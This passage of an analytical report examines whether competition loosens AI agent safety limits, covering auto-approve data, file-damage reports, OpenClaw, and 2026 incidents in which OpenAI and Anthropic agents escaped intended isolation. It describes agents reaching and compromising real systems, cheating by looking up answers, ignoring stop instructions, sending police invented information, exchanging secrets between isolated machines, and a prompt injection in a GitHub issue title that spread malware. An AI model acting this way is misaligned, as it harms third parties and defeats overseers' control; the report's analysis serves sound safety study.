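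Competition can therefore lead companies in the same market to loosen or tighten their limits. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look safer than Meta, and Anthropic had a reason to look safer than both. But the order of the launches is equally weak evidence for a race to the top and a race to the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic both had embarrassing security incidents that summer, which might have made them careful whatever Meta did.

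Customers don't seem to have punished Meta much for a security flaw in Muse. In late September, Meta strengthened Muse's safety warning after an outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's cloud computer (Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026)). Three weeks later, Muse was still at the top of the US App Store.

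### Repairs against a deadline

The best evidence of haste concerns the weeks before Muse's release. Each copy of Muse runs in its own virtual machine. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta had found a flaw that could have let a user escape that machine and reach sensitive internal databases.

Meta's teams started fixing vulnerabilities in the Muse agent on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. They restricted the network addresses that Muse's host machines could contact and reduced what the agents could reach, according to Infobae's *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026). An unnamed source at Meta thought the company had rushed the fixes to avoid delaying the launch. Meta replied that it was proud of its work on Muse's security and had tested the agent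 extensively.

Meta tightened the limits before the release rather than removing a safeguard to meet a date. The complaint is that it should have taken longer. Intense security work before a large launch is fairly normal, as UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch* acknowledges. If the source is right, Meta cared more about the date than about a thorough repair, but companies keep to dates for many reasons, including investors, advertising plans and their own conferences. A message citing a competitor's launch as the reason for the date would be much stronger evidence of rivalry.

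### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both mention competitors in their written safety policies. These policies cover dangerous capabilities and safety in general, and access limits are only one of the things they could affect.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards that the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. One clause covers the case where another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

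- confirms that this has really happened
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that restraint achieves less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, refusing him prevents little harm. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't apply to most access limits, which protect the agent's own user. If her agent leaks her email, she is harmed just as much when other companies' agents leak too.

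The last condition also prevents two developers who both follow the clause from starting a downward race, since neither could go below the other. A third developer without such a clause could still cause both to drop to just above its own level. OpenAI doesn't specify how much more protective it would have to remain.

The clause that lets OpenAI make adjustments because of a rival isn't evidence that it has made any. When OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability in the framework, it required stronger safeguards for the release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In November it wrote that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes because of a rival, so outsiders should be able to tell if it ever uses the clause.

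Anthropic's change went further. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one.

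In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader behaves similarly when everyone's capability is public, which is why close races are so dangerous in the model. A commitment that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead protects least in those races.

These policies are direct evidence that rivals affect how the companies think about safety, but not that rivalry gave any agent access to anyone's email. The dispute over Anthropic's data-retention rule is closer to such evidence, because it includes both a document that mentions rivals and a quick response to a rival. But the rule governed what data Anthropic kept rather than what agents could access, and Anthropic's customers had objected to it before OpenAI offered anything different.

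### A race played for money

Researchers can't rerun company decisions without the rivals, but in an experiment they can control what people know and what they stand to gain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online, had each play a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

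In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| A player's earnings in a round | If the opponent plays Safe | If the opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

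The prize matters far more than the earnings in each round. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them plays Unsafe once and the other doesn't react, the one who took the risk wins by half a step and earns 110.4. Even in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe round creates only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected earnings are about 99. Playing Unsafe every round in that group would reduce expected earnings to about 12, well below the 59 each player earns when both always choose Safe.

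Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People didn't play Unsafe any less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the results that gave the paper its title are exploratory.

The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

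The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

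The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about cause is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken alone. They also caution that the link between one player's choice and the next isn't necessarily causal, because both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI agent's mistakes often hurt other people. And volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from a company with lawyers and a board.

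A follow-up could give some participants the same risks and a fixed target to reach, with no opponent. If they played Unsafe nearly as often as participants who had an opponent, the attraction would be speed rather than rivalry. For now, the experiment is modest evidence that people match a rival's visible risk-taking, but little evidence of how much risk competition creates.

### Car inspections and hospitals

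There is much more data on how competition affects safety in other industries, and the results vary widely. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. These stations were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the car. The researchers concluded that competition had made inspectors more lenient, which was illegal and exposed other people to the pollution.

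Studies of English hospitals found the opposite. From 2006, the government let patients choose between hospitals and paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients had several realistic choices of hospital with areas where they didn't. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and left hospital sooner, at no greater cost. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) also found that deaths from heart attacks fell faster where hospitals faced more competition.

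Some critics doubted the hospital results, partly because heart-attack patients go where the ambulance takes them rather than choosing a hospital. Defenders replied that heart-attack deaths indicate how well a hospital is run overall. The finding is disputed, but it does show that competition doesn't have to make a service more dangerous.

The government restricted prices in both cases, so prices don't explain the difference between them. Inspectors and hospitals had to compete on what their customers wanted. Drivers wanted to pass the test, and the harm from a dirty exhaust fell mostly on others, whereas patients wanted to survive. In terms of the two-developer game, a lenient inspector gains customers and bears little of the damage, while a hospital known for patient deaths loses customers.

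An earlier English reform shows that what customers can see also matters. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors, and could negotiate on price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that this competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths from heart attacks. Because nobody published the death rates, hospitals neglected them and improved waiting times, which buyers could easily observe.

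When a mistake is obvious and hurts the user, as when an agent buys the wrong flight, AI agents resemble the hospitals after 2006. Competition should make agents better at avoiding such mistakes. All three of the new personal agents have approval rules for purchases, which fits that expectation.

The 1990s hospitals are a closer comparison for prompt injection. Users can see approval prompts, much as health authorities could see waiting times, but they can't see how well an agent resists attacks, just as the authorities couldn't see death rates. Prices are also free to fall. A developer can therefore win customers by removing approval prompts, even if security gets worse.

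The emissions tests are the best comparison when the harm falls on people other than the user. Muse's pages about friends and relatives may make it more useful to its owner, but those people have no subscription they could cancel in protest. The problem is worse with agents because a developer that sets a permissive default usually isn't breaking any rule, whereas a lenient inspector in New York was breaking the law and could lose his licence.

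## Do the people and companies that use agents remove the limits themselves?

Users can switch off even strict limits that a developer has set on an agent, and many users of coding agents do. They may find it tedious to approve the agent's actions, they may have come to trust it, or their employer may have decided for them. They may also fear falling behind colleagues and rival firms, which is the only one of these reasons that comes from competition.

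### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The most detailed data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic analysed interactive sessions of Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that its customers had built. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data. Anthropic's staff checked its classifications against internal data where possible.

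At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before acting unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The increase was gradual, and Anthropic suggests that users' trust builds steadily.

However, this compares people with different amounts of experience, and people who reach 750 sessions aren't typical. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so when Anthropic published them in February, nobody had been using the product for more than five months. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five sessions a day. A similar rise could appear even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose casual users auto-approve 15% of their sessions and enthusiasts auto-approve 42%. If 80% of newcomers are casual users, newcomers average about 20%. If only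 enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average there is 42%.

Some users probably did change, but Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to find out how many. Even that wouldn't show that competition was the cause, because the data don't distinguish hobbyists from employees in highly competitive industries. Anthropic also points out that some users may have been adjusting a strict default to suit themselves.

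Users don't necessarily get careless as they gain experience. More experienced users stopped Claude in the middle of its work in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step in advance.

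This is plausible, since users have to be watching an agent to interrupt it. But users who approve each step can refuse an action when prompted, so they have less need to interrupt. Switching to auto-approve would therefore produce some of the increase in interruptions by itself. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more human input. The figures are averages, so the extra interruptions could have come from sessions in which users still approved each step.

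Most interruptions also don't seem to be about safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Watching an agent protects files only if the user can react in time, and an agent can delete a folder before anyone has read its command.

Data on customers' own agents suggest that convenience matters a lot in how closely people supervise them. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people relaxed their supervision only where they trusted the agent, they would presumably supervise hard tasks more closely. The simplest explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps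 grows. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of these agents' actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. People learn this habit from the prompts because the right answer is nearly always yes.

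It isn't surprising that people give up reading prompts, because it takes hours to catch one dangerous command. Suppose a developer sees 200 prompts a day, one in 1,000 of them is dangerous, and she spends five seconds on each, or about 17 minutes a day. If she catches 17% of the dangerous commands, she will catch one about every 29 working days, after eight hours of reading. If she catches only 5%, she will catch one every 100 working days, after 28 hours of reading.

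According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid developers in the company's test blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

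In this test, keeping a human reviewer as well as the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, because careful reviewers would do the same if 97% of commands were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently still read some of what they are asked to approve, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

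Many users had removed some or all of the permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default in August 2026. As of June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. These rules often allowed more than they appeared to. For example, 43% of users had a rule that allowed any code run through a programming language such as Python, and such code can delete or upload files.

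A strict default therefore gave much less protection than it seemed to. If a quarter of sessions have no checks, and users in the other sessions catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did overall, approvals stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the automatic check because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions entirely.

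Anthropic used these habits to justify changing the default, so in this case users loosened the limit first and the developer followed. Anthropic also benefits when customers leave its agent running longer, so it has a reason to read the evidence this way.

Its data from real sessions also favour the automatic check, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also exclude sessions that the system didn't flag.

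### Damage to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent frameworks, the programs that connect a language model to its tools. Most (205) are from GitHub, where users report software problems. The reports include 158 that describe confirmed harm, 49 that demonstrate an attack, and 83 that describe a weakness without showing that it did any damage.

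Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Some of the harm came from tiny mistakes. One agent, trying to delete a file named "~", deleted its user's whole home folder because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved permanent loss.

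Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. Approval prompts that told the user too little contributed to 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, so someone who reads every prompt can still approve something disastrous.

Users also switched off protections that got in the way of their work. Sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs such as running tests and building software. The framework would then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers, people turned the sandbox off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

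A collection like this can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many losses went unreported. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and GitHub Copilot for 28, but Claude Code may simply have had more users doing risky work, or users more inclined to complain in public.

It also can't show how dangerous auto-approve is. Auto-approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, so if 40% of all sessions ran without approvals, those sessions would look about half as risky as the others. If only 25% did, and all 80 auto-approval reports were among the 158 with confirmed harm, those sessions would look about three times as risky.

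Zhong and colleagues think users shouldn't have to choose between constant permission prompts and no protection. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions for the user. In 11 other tasks, the researchers hid a destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed it in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. These are the researchers' own tests, and the system protects only files, so it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a foolish email. But the results suggest that people could have much of the convenience of auto-approve with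 less of the danger.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly after its release in November 2025, began as the work of one programmer, Peter Steinberger. It can manage an inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. It also acts without waiting for a request. Krebs on Security observed that it is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

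OpenClaw became very popular in January 2026. By 2 March it had about 247,000 stars on GitHub, although a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that someone uses the software. In late January a developer had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Less than a week later, Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, though this doesn't show how many people were running them.

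The agent's origin does not fit well with the view that commercial rivalry opened up this kind of access. Steinberger was a solo founder who gave his software away and had no market share to defend. People gave his agent access to their accounts because they wanted what it could do, or at least to try it.

Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting her email anyway. She was watching and tried to stop it from her phone, but couldn't and had to run to her computer. Her experience is a reason not to rely too much on the interruptions that Anthropic measured.

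Her request for confirmation was also only an instruction, which nothing outside the model enforced. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which an agent ignored explicit instructions. Another common failure, which contributed to 28 reports, occurred when a session ran so long that the instructions dropped out of the text the agent was working from.

Many people also set OpenClaw up badly. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, found hundreds of installations whose control pages were open to the internet. An outsider could read the agent's passwords and keys and months of private messages, and could message the owner's contacts in the owner's name. James Wilson, a technology editor at the security news show *Risky Business*, thought far too many users were installing OpenClaw on their personal devices without isolating it first.

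Some people got OpenClaw without choosing to install it. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing one. On 28 January an attacker filed a report with hidden instructions in its title. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines. The users hadn't loosened any limits themselves, but Cline's makers had given the sorting agent more access than it needed and let strangers write to it.

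### Bans, and products to replace OpenClaw

Some employers responded quickly. Jason Grad, chief executive of a small internet company called Massive, told his 20 employees on 26 January to keep the agent off company hardware and work accounts. None of them had installed it yet, according to an Ars Technica article quoted by SoylentNews. The chief executive of a large software company saw no need for a special ban because the company's devices run only about 15 approved programs.

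A Meta executive warned his team that they could lose their jobs for using OpenClaw on their usual work computers, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) calls the warning a ban by Meta, but the executive's own account covers only his team. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that state agencies and large banks in China received similar warnings.

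Massive soon saw a business opportunity. It tested OpenClaw on isolated machines in the cloud, and in February it released ClawPod, which lets OpenClaw agents browse the web through Massive's network. To make money, Massive extended what other people's agents could reach, but it still kept OpenClaw off its own systems unless protections were in place. OpenAI similarly sells wider access than it allows its own engineers.

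Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that larger companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and Perplexity, were "fast-tracking" alternative agents that businesses would find more acceptable. Nvidia released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure. Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people start Claude Cowork tasks from their phones while the agent works on their computer. Perplexity presented itself as the safer choice and previewed an agent with access to files on a Mac. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that such agents require, said every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy".

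This is better evidence of rivalry than the similar launch dates of Muse and dots, because the companies were openly responding to a particular product. But they competed on safety as well as access. Someone who moves from an unprotected OpenClaw to a well-isolated agent becomes safer, while someone who avoided OpenClaw but now connects her files to a respectable company's version takes on a new risk. One enthusiast claimed that Dispatch did 90% of what OpenClaw does in a "90% more secure way". Even if that meant each user faced a tenth of the risk, the total risk would be higher once Dispatch had more than ten times as many users as OpenClaw.

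Microsoft changed its position fastest. In March its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called OpenClaw innovative but said that if Microsoft launched it, people would think the company was "launching a virus". Three months later, Microsoft launched Scout, an always-on agent built on OpenClaw that acts across users' Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint accounts, Reworked reported.

Scout grew partly out of an assistant that a Microsoft employee, Omar Shahine, had made for his family. Microsoft says he had divided it into several agents, each with its own security profile and access to tools. By 1 May, more than 3,000 people a day were testing a related version inside the company, up from 100 the week before (GeekWire).

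An internal plan seen by 404 Media called the first phase of the launch "Make people addicted". This is good evidence of a commercial motive, but not of rivalry. Microsoft may have feared losing customers after OpenClaw's success, or simply learned from it that people wanted such an agent.

### Why people grant more access

Employers' decisions are the easiest cause to identify. Garner Health made Claude Code's automatic check the default for all 550 of its employees. Employees there may work without approvals even if they don't trust the agent and wouldn't mind the prompts. An employer's mistake can also affect far more people than one user's. Axios, citing the Financial Times, reports that someone at Amazon Web Services gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

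Trust and fatigue are harder to tell apart, because both lead people to check less. If trust is the cause, people should check less as the agent's results improve. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That fits trust, at least among people who work for the company that makes the agent. Fatigue fits the paid testers better, because their vigilance fell within a single session, before they had much new evidence that the agent was safe.

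Competition could add to the pressure because agents seem to get more done when they ask for permission less often. Anthropic says that among its business customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). A gain of that size could set off the kind of adoption race that OpenAI warned about. Workers whose managers count finished work might also feel pressure to keep up with colleagues. However, the most productive developers may have adopted it first, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. O'Reilly thinks the economics of agents make widespread adoption "inevitable", whatever the security risks, but this general prediction doesn't show why any particular firm has loosened its limits.

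Claude Code usage data offers some evidence that people may loosen their control over agents even without a rival. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests the decline may be partly because people returned from the holidays and swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. If so, they left the agent alone longest on hobby projects, when they had no competitor to beat. But the number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, and an influx of beginners could also explain the decline.

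An employer could test the effect of peer pressure by giving auto mode to some teams, chosen at random. If people in the other teams began bypassing approvals after seeing colleagues finish more work, peer influence would be the likely reason. The employer would also have to ask those people whether they now trusted the agent more, because colleagues share good experiences as well as creating pressure to keep up. The clearest sign of competitive pressure would be people who turned off approvals even though they still distrusted the agent.

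## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic cut off live internet access in 2026, and how far did the cuts reach?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut agents off from the live internet in training or testing, because agents had repeatedly reached systems they weren't authorised to use. Neither company removed live access from the agents it sells. Competition doesn't always loosen limits, since these two close rivals both tightened an expensive one, but they did it where customers wouldn't notice.

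### From July to October

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with reduced safeguards, could break into computer systems. It intended to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

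OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI removed the exposed passwords, rebuilt the service and went on testing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that failure didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing, and that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

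The announcement prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

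OpenAI described its response to the July incident on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Straight after the incident, it had paused research runs in which its most advanced ("frontier") models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

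In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic announced rules for cybersecurity tests run by its own staff and by outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards. By default, these tests run in a sandbox with no internet access, which the tester must confirm before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

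Three weeks later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to be offline, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, a top-priority alert reached staff within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The model carried on for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it, though OpenAI had told its teams in August to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI then paused frontier training until 1 October.

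On 9 October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking. Its wider search had found Claude misbehaving during ordinary web tasks. In one case, Claude submitted an online form although it had been told to stop before submitting, and in another it sent the police a tip containing invented information. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

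On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without live internet access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, places this shift two weeks after Anthropic's. The announcement did come then, but the change itself was probably earlier. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI said the September model had found a way out of its "offline world", the company's name for its offline web. The offline world must therefore have existed by 20 September, so OpenAI wasn't copying Anthropic's October decision.

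### What stayed connected

The two companies' cuts overlap less than the headlines suggest:

| Kind of work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live internet for frontier models | Computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default; higher-risk environments paused in summer |
| Cybersecurity tests | Stronger isolation since August | No internet by default since August, with exceptions |
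| Other internal tests | Mostly without the live web | Live access restricted since 9 October |
| Released products | Live access continues | Live access continues |

OpenAI's announcement was mainly about training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which leaves room for some live tests. Anthropic's October decision applied to evaluations but not to the company's internal use of Claude. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had also submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during that internal use.

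OpenAI's training machines still have some connections to the outside. After the July incident, the company kept those used by services for measurement, logging and checking identities. When it set agents to look for weaknesses, they found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network rules. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. The cutoff is therefore a rule about what OpenAI's models may reach, and its effectiveness depends on how well the rule is enforced.

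Neither cut applied to products. Anthropic says its August rules for testers don't apply to customers who use models with normal safeguards. OpenAI launched dots while its frontier training was still paused.

Companies have good reasons to treat products differently from cybersecurity tests. The tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles, and companies run them thousands of times with the usual safeguards reduced. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic believes its standard safeguards would have blocked what Claude did in the three incidents the company reported in July.

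But even with a lower rate of incidents per task, products could cause more incidents than tests if they do far more work. If customers' agents performed 1,000 times as many tasks as test agents, at a hundredth of the risk per task, they would cause ten times as many incidents. Most customers don't ask for anything like a hacking test, so the real risk per task could be much lower. The October cases are harder to dismiss, because customers use browser agents to fill in forms and look things up on websites. These cases suggest that the companies' policies separate risky tests from safe products too sharply.

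### Learning from a stored copy

OpenAI's offline web has an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*. Agents can search, open pages, use apps and work with other agents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) also mentions simulated web environments, which, unlike plain copies of pages, can respond when an agent presses a button.

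Without live internet access, a browser agent should still be able to learn much of what it needs, such as how to choose search terms, compare sources and find the right field in a form. The developer can also repeat a task many times under identical conditions, which makes it easier to tell whether the model has improved, and can plant a prompt injection in a stored page without endangering a real site's visitors.

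Testing agents on a stored copy of the web can also make the results more trustworthy. OpenAI identified attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident. If the developer leaves the answers out of the stored copy, an agent has to solve the task itself.

The main loss from cutting off live access is realism. A simulated airline can accept a booking, but it won't run out of seats, redesign its website overnight or flag the customer as a bot unless someone has programmed it to. Agents trained in simulations may be worse at handling such surprises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live access in a cybersecurity test. The model took unauthorised actions on real systems, which the institute reported on 4 August. A few days earlier, Anthropic had called for a broader discussion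 of how to weigh the realism of live access against its risks.

A poor copy could also encourage the behaviour that isolation is meant to contain. If a page is missing, a task may have no solution, and agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways around them. The test that led to the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm before they begin that every challenge is solvable.

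A model trained entirely on realistic copies of websites might also learn that its actions on a website have no consequences, and could then act carelessly in a customer's browser. Neither company seems to have measured this risk. In Anthropic's July incidents, Claude repeatedly mistook real systems for parts of a simulation. The developer could reduce the risk by rewarding the model for treating every site as real, but someone would have to check that this works on live sites.

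### What the isolation cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards for research had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The two pauses in training add up to about 25 days, roughly a quarter of the period from July to September, although they covered somewhat different work and other research continued. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's projects were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

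OpenAI runs automated checks on what its models do and, where available, on their reasoning. It says these checks use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor, though this varies a lot. A company with a fixed supply of computers that monitored everything at that rate would get about 17% less other work done (1 ÷ 1.2 is about 0.83). The extra 20% is much less than the doubling OpenAI had feared in 2023, but it is still a lot of computing power to give up during a shortage.

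Even with the offline web, OpenAI still has to monitor agents to detect communication between them, because disconnecting them doesn't prevent it. In tests, agents with no network connection exchanged secrets between separate virtual machines.

Anthropic mainly gave up staff time. Starting in April, before any of the incidents came to light, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict security criteria before returning to its previous work. In October, Anthropic also ended some public evaluations or moved them offline, which makes its results harder to compare with those of companies that still run the live versions.

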